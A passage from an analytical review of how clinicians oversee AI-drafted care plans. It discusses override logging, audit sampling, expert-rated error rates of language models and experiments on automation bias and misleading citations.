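An auditor can't infer from an empty or meaningless reason that the clinician failed to think or made a bad decision. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Riyadh overrides and considered 79% appropriate. Much of the problem was the volume of alerts. Nearly 80% were warnings about duplicate drugs, and a physician could trigger several by combining tablet strengths to make up one warfarin dose.

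Even genuine reasons may not reach the person who needs them. Russ, Chen and colleagues note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (2015) that pharmacists who review orders often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous. At the sites Wright and colleagues studied, some clinicians chose "defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily tell the pharmacist. Similarly, a physician reviewing a care plan could leave the potassium test to the cardiologist without the cardiologist being told.

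Using short menus that fit the item and asking only about changes that affect safety should both reduce filler. Wright and colleagues also recommend letting clinicians order the monitoring from the alert, which only one of their ten sites had done, for a small number of interactions. If selecting "will monitor" opened an order for a potassium test, the auditor could look for the order and its result without interpreting the promise.

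### Two clinics with the same override rate

Suppose two clinics each use software that drafts 1,000 care plan items, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Reviewers at each clinic override 100 items.

| Recommendation | Clinic A: accepted | Clinic A: overridden | Clinic B: accepted | Clinic B: overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 880 | 20 | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

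Both clinics override 10% of recommendations. Clinic A's reviewers catch 80 of the 100 wrong items, such as a recommendation to start metformin at an eGFR of 38. Clinic B's reviewers catch only 10 of the 100 and also reject 90 sound recommendations. They override right and wrong items at the same 10% rate, as they would if they chose at random.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a confidence-scoring system reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and interprets this as closer agreement between clinicians and the AI. That may be correct, but overrides would also fall if clinicians stopped checking the AI's output.

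Overrides are not always the safer choice either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images on their own, then saw the answer from an image-reading AI system (not a language model). When the two disagreed, the final diagnosis was correct in 379 of 395 cases where the clinician accepted the AI's answer, but in only 33 of 104 where the clinician rejected it. Fewer overrides would have improved the results in that study. The outpatient prescribers would also have done better to override fewer kidney alerts, because they were dismissing valid warnings.

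### Why acceptances need a record too

Researchers who study alerts mostly review overrides, which shows them what share were appropriate. Reviewing only overrides would distinguish Clinic A, where 80 of the 100 were justified, from Clinic B, where 10 were. But it would miss the larger number of uncaught errors at Clinic C, also invented, whose software produces 300 wrong items per 1,000. If Clinic C's reviewers also override 80 wrong items and 20 right ones, it has the same override rate and share of justified overrides as Clinic A. Yet 220 wrong items reach its signed plans, compared with 20 at Clinic A.

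To find the difference, an auditor has to sample the accepted items. Each of the three clinics accepted 900. In a random sample of 200 from each, the auditor would expect about four errors at Clinic A, 20 at Clinic B and 49 at Clinic C. The auditor can only do this check if the log keeps accepted items along with the data behind them.

Clinicians sometimes accept harmful recommendations from language models. In the Kenyan clinics described in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The way software presents its answer may also affect acceptance. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses followed the model's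 top suggestion 80% of the time when both it and the explanation were wrong, compared with 30.6% for physicians who received a plain answer. A log of acceptances should therefore include how the software displayed each recommendation.

Logs that record only disagreements can also miss errors that arise after the clinician and the AI initially agree. In the ear study, 46 diagnoses that clinicians first got right ended up wrong, and in 33 of these the clinician and the AI had initially agreed.

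The labels "accepted" and "overridden" are also too coarse for much of what clinicians do. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, clinicians partly followed the language model's advice in 57.3% of 1,000 encounters with urgent warnings. A clinician might also cancel a drug when an alert appears and reorder it a minute later, which a simple count would record as an acceptance. The log needs to include the wording before and after each change, and enough later events to show whether the change lasted.

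### A minimal override record

An auditor can work with a few fields if each refers to a single decision. In the invented example below, the physician has dismissed a warning about potassium, kept spironolactone in the heart failure patient's plan, and added the missing blood test.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Spironolactone order, with its interaction warning | Separates this decision from the rest of the plan |
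| Original text | "Start spironolactone 25 mg every other day"; "May raise potassium with ramipril" | Preserves both the recommendation and the warning |
| Final text | Same drug and dose; potassium and kidney tests on day six | Distinguishes a partial change from a rejection |
| Reason | "Benefit outweighs risk; test ordered" | Explains a choice that the text alone can't explain |
| Evidence consulted | Potassium 4.6, eGFR 38, monitoring advice on the drug label | Lets the auditor judge the decision by what was available |
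| Person | Name and role of the discharging physician | Identifies who decided, even if someone else typed the order |
| Time | 10:43, before signature | Places the decision in order with new results and other edits |
| Later outcome | Potassium 4.9 on day six; drug continued | Confirms that the test took place and what it found |

The software can fill in most of this without the physician's input, including the wording, the user and the time, and it can add the test result later. The "evidence consulted" entry is less certain, because a log can't show what the physician read. A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right, because missing a single test wouldn't harm most patients.

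The same record can also cover acceptances and additions. When a reviewer accepts an item, the original and final text are identical and there is usually no reason. If the reviewer notices that nobody has ordered the potassium test and adds it, the "original text" field stays empty and the final text contains the new order. Counting these additions would give the hospital only a partial measure of what its software omits, because the count would exclude omissions the reviewer didn't notice.

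### Using the records, and the effect of liability

Recorded reasons for an override can help a clinician defend the decision. Wright and colleagues list documentation for a possible malpractice claim among the common purposes of collecting these reasons, along with informing pharmacists, making prescribers justify their overrides and improving the alerts.

An institution can use the same entries to find faults in its own software. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied free-text override comments at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. Of 282 alert rules that fired during the study, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers compared a sample of the comments with patients' charts and the rules' logic, and found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken and another 13 did not account for important clinical information.

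One broken rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample) instead of a number. After staff corrected the rule, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. One physician responded "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" to an alert from another rule, which recommended prescribing a beta blocker. Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the software classed it separately, so the rule fired for patients who were already taking it.

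Irritated comments helped identify faulty rules. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often their comments contained annoyed words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Ranking the rules by frequency of comments did worse than chance. Partners now sends all comments from the previous day to the team that maintains the alerts.

A developer could learn more by combining records from several hospitals. If reviewers at all of them delete metformin because the draft relied on an old eGFR, the fault is probably in how the software selects data. If only one hospital reports the problem, the more likely cause is its connection to the laboratory. If hospitals send their records to the developer, the records would also show when the developer learned of the fault and how long the correction took.

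Fear of liability could make all of these records less truthful. A physician may choose "will monitor" as the reason for an override because it sounds responsible, or accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid leaving a record of rejecting it. Hospitals might remove free-text boxes after a lawyer points out how an angry comment would look to a jury. Developers might prefer not to receive reports that prove they knew about a fault. These are plausible predictions, not findings. Wright, Alsaidan and their colleagues counted the reasons clinicians chose but did not ask whether they had a lawsuit in mind.

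Managers can add to the pressure by setting a target override rate. A reviewer at Clinic B could meet any target by changing more or fewer items, without catching any more errors.

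## How often AI-written plans are wrong, as rated by experts

An auditor who samples accepted items needs some idea of how many errors to expect. The earlier example used invented error rates of 10% and 30%. Researchers estimate real rates by asking physicians, nurses or pharmacists to grade the software's output. The care managers described earlier graded 11 complete care plans from ChatGPT-5. Larger studies tend to cover narrower documents, such as consultation advice, drug lists, visit notes and discharge summaries.

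### Severe harm in consultation advice

In *First, do NOHARM* (posted December 2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a test from electronic consultations. In these, a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist answers from the health record. Each answer addresses one clinical question, so it is narrower than a care plan, but it contains the same kinds of items: tests, drugs, counselling, referrals and follow-up.

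The researchers selected 100 cases from Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Eight language models proposed both good and bad actions for each case. Physicians merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a good answer should include the action, and 3 or less meant that it should not. Scores further from the middle meant that an error would cause more serious harm. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counted as a severe error if all three physicians gave that score. Otherwise, the error dropped one level.

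Suppose the panel had rated "test potassium within a week of starting spironolactone" for the heart failure patient. If all three physicians gave it a 9, omitting the test would have been a severe error. If one of them gave it an 8 instead, the omission would have been moderate and counted a third as much in the study's main score.

The 2026 version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. A physician who followed the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

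The trade news site PPC Land listed results for named systems from the December 2025 version:

| System | Severe errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| AMBOSS LiSA 1.0 (a clinical search tool) | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| o4 mini | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.1 |

These figures count errors, and one case can contain several. The team also changed the scoring for the 2026 version, so the difference between 11.8 and 2.9 does not measure how much the software improved.

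Several features of the test affect the rates. The grading program often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the primary care physician. On the other hand, language models proposed the actions that the experts rated, so an action that all eight models overlooked could count as an omission only if a physician added it to the list. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of harm in real care.

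They also wrote ten variants of each case, adding or changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants. The patient record used for a care plan usually contains many such details. These results suggest that an old note about a sprained wrist might change the heart failure patient's drug orders, even though it should not.

### Newer models and conflicting rankings

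Wu and colleagues released results in mid-July 2026 for systems including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Doximity Ask, a clinical tool, came first. The chief executive of OpenEvidence, a competitor, objected that a rigorous study would not let systems ask for "re-tests" and noted that the work had not been peer-reviewed.

Wu and colleagues report that one system was being updated when they tested it by hand, and that they published both the original and repeat results. To limit cheating, they kept 70% of the cases private. They also trained two models on the public cases to see what memorisation would look like. Both did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems in the study showed that pattern. This is good evidence that the systems had not memorised the public cases, but it does not settle whether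 allowing a repeat was fair.

The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe harm in that study, but general-purpose models did better in a test by NYU Langone researchers. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 100 questions from physicians. The two teams used different questions and grading methods. Given these conflicting results, a hospital can't assume that a product built for medicine is safer.

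Some of the available scores for the latest models are based on AI-written reference answers rather than expert ratings. On Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8 across 900 cases, while the weakest model scored -116.6, worse than a policy of escalating every patient. Some of the models used to write the reference answers also appear in the ranking, and clinicians have not finished checking the answers. The developers excluded some cases that turned out to be harder. In an audit, 27.0% of answers to the excluded cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% for the cases they kept. The ranking may therefore overstate how well the models do for complex patients, who are the most likely to need a care plan.

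### Earlier ratings of drug and diabetes plans

Two older studies are closer to care plans, but their models are out of date. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) tested four models in autumn 2023 by having them write drug regimens for seven invented intensive care patients. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every regimen without knowing which model had written it. They reported at least one potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4's regimens, 28.6% for Llama-2-70b, 38.8% for GPT-3.5 and 57.1% for Claude-2.

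*Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models* (Mondal, Naskar and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 50 real patients with type 2 diabetes in West Bengal. GPT-4 and three physicians each wrote a management plan for every patient, and a researcher compared the plans with a reference based on American diabetes guidelines. GPT-4 left out more drugs than the physicians did (1.76 per plan against 1.15) but added fewer unnecessary ones (0.40 against 0.68). Their doses were similarly accurate.

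Eight of GPT-4's 50 plans (16%) had safety problems. Five raised the risk of low blood sugar. One continued saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, in a patient with heart failure, and another increased the dose of atorvastatin despite abnormal liver tests. Both drugs were familiar, and a reviewer would have needed a fact from elsewhere in the record to see the problem. The researchers did not check the physicians' plans for safety in the same way, so it is unknown whether 16% was worse than ordinary practice.

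### Errors in the notes and summaries behind a plan

Software may draft a care plan from documents that a language model has already written, such as visit notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured errors in these notes. They generated 450 notes from 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. For each note, two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and looked for relevant statements that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

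The doctors rated 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations, meaning the transcript didn't support them. Of these, 84 were major, and major hallucinations were most common in the plan section. The notes also omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

The percentages look small because they are per sentence, and each note has about 29 sentences and each transcript about 110. There was roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes.

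These averages combine good and bad set-ups. In one comparison, a more structured prompt reduced major hallucinations across 25 notes from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another set-up, in which the model broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Developers of care plan software might add such a step to make the source material easier to handle, but they would need to test whether it loses information.

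AI-written hospital discharge summaries also contain errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Physician reviewers, who did not know which were which, found an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per physician summary. They rated the AI summaries as more concise but less comprehensive.

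Most of the errors were unlikely to do much harm. On a scale from 0 to 7, potential harm averaged 0.84 per AI summary and 0.36 per physician's summary. One AI summary reached 4, the level at which permanent harm is possible, but no physician's summary did. The analysis dates from July 2024, so current models may perform differently.

An error in a summary can carry over into the care plan without creating a contradiction that a reviewer could notice. Suppose a ward physician tells a heart failure patient that her potassium will be checked next week, but the software that writes her discharge summary leaves this out. A second program drafts the care plan from the summary, which mentions spironolactone but no blood test. The plan matches the summary, so the reviewer would have to check the conversation or the drug label to discover that the test is missing.

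A hallucination in the summary can make a bad order look well supported. If the summary wrongly states that the patient has taken metformin for years, the plan may include "continue metformin" and link to that sentence as its source. A reviewer who follows the link will find a sentence that matches the plan, and would need a link to the pharmacy record to discover the error.

### Wrong inclusions compared with omissions

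Omissions outnumber wrong inclusions in several of these studies. *IatroBench* (2026), which tested six models, found the same imbalance when it scored harm from what answers included separately from harm from what they left out. That evidence is weaker because Anthropic's Opus did the scoring and was also one of the models tested.

| Study | Wrong inclusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: severe errors in consultation advice | Under 20% | Over 80% |
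| Asgari and colleagues: major errors in 450 notes | 84 | 286 |
| Mondal and colleagues: drugs per diabetes plan, GPT-4 | 0.40 unnecessary | 1.76 missing |
| Mondal and colleagues: drugs per diabetes plan, physicians | 0.68 unnecessary | 1.15 missing |
| *IatroBench*: average harm score, by model | 0.61 at most | 0.79 to 2.28 |

Part of the imbalance comes from how researchers count omissions. The more actions they expect in a good answer, the more a model can omit, and a short answer will miss many of them. The physicians in the diabetes study also omitted more drugs than they wrongly added. But they omitted fewer than two drugs for each unnecessary one, compared with more than four for GPT-4. The number of expected actions therefore can't fully explain the imbalance.

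Changing a tool's instructions can also affect its performance. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete recommendations, the general language models improved, but the clinical tools got worse. The researchers suggest this happened because the clinical tools' developers had already tuned the built-in instructions. A hospital that adds "be thorough" to a product's prompt should test the effect before relying on it.

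These results matter for how reviewers divide their time, because reading the draft closely can uncover a wrong order but not a missing test. (How often reviewers notice either kind of error is a question for controlled experiments.)

### Differences between 9,600 nursing plans

Some faults show only when plans are compared. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 wrote different nursing plans for patients who differed only in sex, age, income, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The researchers at Wuhan University used the same invented situation throughout, in which a heart patient becomes upset and insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for each of 96 patient profiles.

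Two researchers read all 9,600 plans and recorded which of eight themes each one contained. They estimated how much each patient characteristic changed the chance of a theme appearing, holding the others constant. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to mention adjustments to the patient's surroundings than plans for the comparison group. Plans for older patients were 33% more likely to cover pain management and 62% more likely to cover family support. Plans for patients with less education were 10% more likely to cover family support.

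The researchers describe these differences as bias, but some may not be mistakes. A patient's age can be a good reason to consider pain or involve the family. Income is a weaker reason to leave out changes to a patient's surroundings, although a planner might consider what the patient can afford. The study covers only one model and one brief incident on a ward, so its figures can't be applied to discharge plans.

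Two experienced cardiology nurses rated 500 of the plans for safety, completeness and suitability for practice. The average was 4.47 out of 5, so a reviewer would probably consider most of the plans good. Plans for urban patients scored slightly higher for completeness than plans for rural patients (by 0.22 points) and slightly lower for safety (by 0.09 points).

A reviewer who sees one plan therefore can't detect the pattern. Suppose 70% of plans for high-income patients recommend a change to the patient's surroundings, compared with 63% for low-income patients. If a low-income patient's plan lacks the recommendation, that doesn't show unequal treatment, because 30% of plans for high-income patients lack it too. A careful reviewer might add the recommendation to that plan but would still learn nothing about the others.

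An auditor would need about 700 plans from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The patients in the two groups would also have to be similar in health, because low-income patients in a real hospital may have different illnesses. It may be easier to copy the Wuhan method by taking stored prompts, changing only the patient's income, running each version many times and comparing the results.

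### How far the experts agree

Every error rate here depends on ratings by experts, who sometimes disagree. Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. They counted any three scores within two points as agreement, so scores of 7, 8 and 9 qualified. Physicians who gave those scores would all want the action in the plan, but one would consider its omission a mild error and another a severe one. The 95.5% is therefore better evidence of agreement about what to do than about how much an omission matters.

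Physicians also judged whether a written answer covered a given action. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.784, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program that graded the full study agreed with the physicians about as well, at 0.804. This supports using it to compare an answer with a list of actions that experts have already rated.

AI graders do not always agree this well with one another. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which language models acting as judges hardly agreed on absolute scores (0.042 on a similar scale), although each model was consistent with itself. Before a hospital lets a model grade its care plans, it should compare the model's grades with those of its own clinicians. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites a physician-led evaluation that found unsafe content in 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to patients' questions.

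When reviewers disagree, the error rate can depend heavily on how their ratings are combined. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, seven pharmacists each reviewed GPT-3.5's regimens for seven intensive care cases. They reported a life-threatening recommendation in 19 of the 49 reviews, which gives the paper's figure of 38.8%. At least one pharmacist reported such a recommendation in every case, so the rate would be 100% if one report were enough to count a case. If all seven pharmacists had to agree, at most two of the seven cases (29%) could count.

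The nurses who rated the 500 nursing plans agreed more closely, with kappa values of 0.76 to 0.81. They had a detailed manual and had practised using the scale together beforehand. In the diabetes study, the three physicians' ratings were only moderately consistent, at 0.51 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those values are for the average of the three physicians' ratings. For a single physician, they would be about 0.26 to 0.41, and a care plan usually has only one reviewer.

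One reviewer's verdict is therefore stronger evidence on an item with a clear threshold, such as the metformin order, than on a matter of judgement, such as the spironolactone dose. An auditor counting errors in plans should have two clinicians rate the items independently and should report the items they disagree on separately, because forcing a single answer would make the error rate look more certain than it is.

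## Whether reviewers catch errors in controlled experiments

Experts who grade AI-written plans know they are looking for faults, while a reviewer on a ward doesn't know whether a given draft contains any. To test reviewers under those conditions, researchers put known errors into AI-drafted text, or deliberately give clinicians wrong advice, and count how many errors they miss. These experiments have used patient messages, consultation notes and short diagnostic cases rather than full care plans, so their results only partly apply.

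### Four faulty drafts among 18 patient messages

The experiment closest to pre-signature review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in npj Digital Medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises its design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

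Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis.

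Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, for each faulty draft at least four of the 20 must have made edits but left the error in. An edit log would record them as active reviewers. An auditor who finds changes in a signed care plan therefore can't assume that the reviewer found what was wrong with it.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but they show that a physician's confidence in the software is a poor guide to the errors that physician missed.

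The results show that review was a weak safeguard, but they don't show how many errors the AI drafts caused, because the experiment had no group of physicians who answered the messages without a draft. Some physicians working without one might also have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. If the reviewer of the heart failure patient's plan had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each of its two faults, there would be an eight-in-nine chance that the reviewer would sign the plan with at least one fault still in it.

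### Google's reviewers and 60 simulated consultations

Google's randomised simulation, in which 20 physicians used the clinician cockpit, tested physician oversight without planting errors. Vedadi and colleagues had actors play each of 60 patient scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three wrote a note and a patient message under the same rule to leave diagnosis and advice to the reviewer. The reviewers, who had a median of 12 years' experience, didn't know whether a person or AMIE had written the draft. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient.

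The reviewers accepted 93.3% of the messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the same share as for AMIE, and 80% of those from early-career physicians. Reviewers can therefore accept human drafts at high rates too, at least when they can't tell who wrote them.

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a full text consultation in an earlier Google study. The two times come from different experiments, so differences between the experiments may explain part of the time saved. In the newer experiment, AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than cases drafted by humans, probably because AMIE's notes were longer.

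Independent physicians then compared the notes before and after editing. Across AMIE's 60 scenarios, the edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in four, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. Edits to the human drafts improved the diagnoses more often, in about one scenario in five or six.

AMIE's drafts left less room for improvement. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, according to an automated grader, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. When reviewers edited the management plans, they tended to make AMIE's recommended investigations worse and its follow-up recommendations better. The follow-up result is encouraging because that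 is the part of the heart failure patient's plan that needs help.

The evaluators rated only half of the reviewers' final decisions on AMIE's cases as appropriate. They had three possible verdicts, and the breakdown explains the low figure:

| Evaluators' verdict on AMIE's cases | Share | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Decision appropriate | 50.0% | 30 |
| Message not edited appropriately | 43.3% | 26 |
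| Not enough information to decide | 6.7% | 4 |

Most of the criticism was thus about the content of the approved message, such as something the reviewer should have added, removed or left alone. It was seldom about the reviewer failing to call the patient in for another consultation. The human drafts led to even fewer appropriate decisions (40.0% and 28.3% for the two groups).

This result should not be read as a 50% failure rate for physician review, because the reviewers had no training in the task and only two options at the end. Reviewers and evaluators may also have had different clinics in mind, with different expectations about what belongs in a note. Evaluators rated the overall quality of the overseen consultation as poor or worse in only 20% of AMIE's scenarios. The researchers planted no errors, so they had no fixed list of faults from which to calculate a detection rate. They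 report that reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, but they based this on reading the edits and did not count the corrections.

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. Better drafts would contain fewer errors but could also give an editing physician more chances to make them worse, as happened here with the diagnoses. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, and the consultations were entirely by text, with actors.

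### Trials that gave physicians wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to be offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and offered the other half sound recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

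Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The rate of correct first-choice diagnoses differed by 18.3 percentage points.

The average understates the effect on the three faulty cases. Both groups received the same advice in the other three, so if they did equally well on those, the difference on the faulty cases was about 28 points.

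However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect help from the right advice rather than harm from the wrong advice. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation might still have scored below a colleague who was shown the correct answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 participants, six more than the results cover, and six people could shift the estimate in a trial this small.

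All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. The course did not fully protect them, and it is unknown whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it. In a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy warnings beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that the way advice is displayed can help even trained physicians.

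Physicians can also fail to use available evidence that contradicts an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians incorrect AI classifications. In one experiment, a treatment worked equally well in both groups of patients, and in another it worked in neither. The physicians trusted the classifications both times and did not use the available information to override them. In the second experiment, they didn't notice that the treatment was useless. A care plan reviewer could similarly have the eGFR of 38 on the screen and still accept the metformin.

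### Citations that make a wrong answer look right

Clinicians in interviews often asked for sources beside the software's recommendations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested what physicians do with such sources (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Their system, CORA, looks up passages in guidelines and textbooks, answers a question from them and cites the ones it used. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could host itself.

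Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and marked whether each passage supported that answer. The physician could then change the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's output and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

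| Physician's view of the cited passages | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| None supported it | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, no passage could truly have supported its answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages were on the right topic without proving the point, and that physicians mistook them for proof. The researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences, so the physicians did not have to search for them.

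These percentages come from only 48 decisions in which the physician was right and CORA wrong. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. The rating would then partly result from the physician's trust rather than cause it. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether citations helped or hurt overall.

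A reviewer could easily make this mistake with the metformin order. The order gives the US label's starting dose, so a link to the dosing section would lead to text that matches it word for word. But whether this patient can take metformin depends on the passage about kidney function. A reviewer who saw the matching dose and moved on would have checked a source and been misled by it. Reviewers still need sources, but the software should link each drug to the passage about whether this patient can take it and show her own result beside it.

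Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers catch errors made by other kinds of AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians used image-reading software with systematically biased predictions. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and to 63.9% when the software also explained them, a difference too small to rule out chance.

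### Experience helps, but not enough

In most of these experiments, more experienced clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The largest effects come from image reading, where the advice is a category or a score instead of a page of text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

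Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to rate the mammogram correctly, but they still erred more than half the time, either by following the software or by making a different mistake.

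In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback from imaging software lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an index in which a value above 1 means that wrong advice misled clinicians. Medical students scored 1.4, and physicians with 11 or more years of experience scored 0.9. A second index showed that these physicians were also less likely than students to stick to their own mistakes when the software was right, so they were not simply being stubborn.

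There is less evidence about the effect of experience when the AI is a language model. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast imaging cases alongside risk estimates from a language model. Residents at the higher level of training had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level (odds ratio 0.09). With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the finding.

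Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the most favourable result for physicians. Wrong answers with fluent explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady, and resilience increased with clinical experience. This conflicts with the radiology experiment described earlier, in which physicians shown a list of possible diagnoses usually followed a wrong top suggestion. The form of the answer and the difficulty of the cases may each matter as much as the reader's expertise, since a specialist who recognises a condition at once has little need of the software's answer.

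Years in practice may also be too broad a measure of the experience needed to review a care plan. A senior surgeon who signs the heart failure patient's discharge plan may know less about starting spironolactone when kidney function is reduced than a pharmacist two years out of training.

### Why errors get past a reviewer

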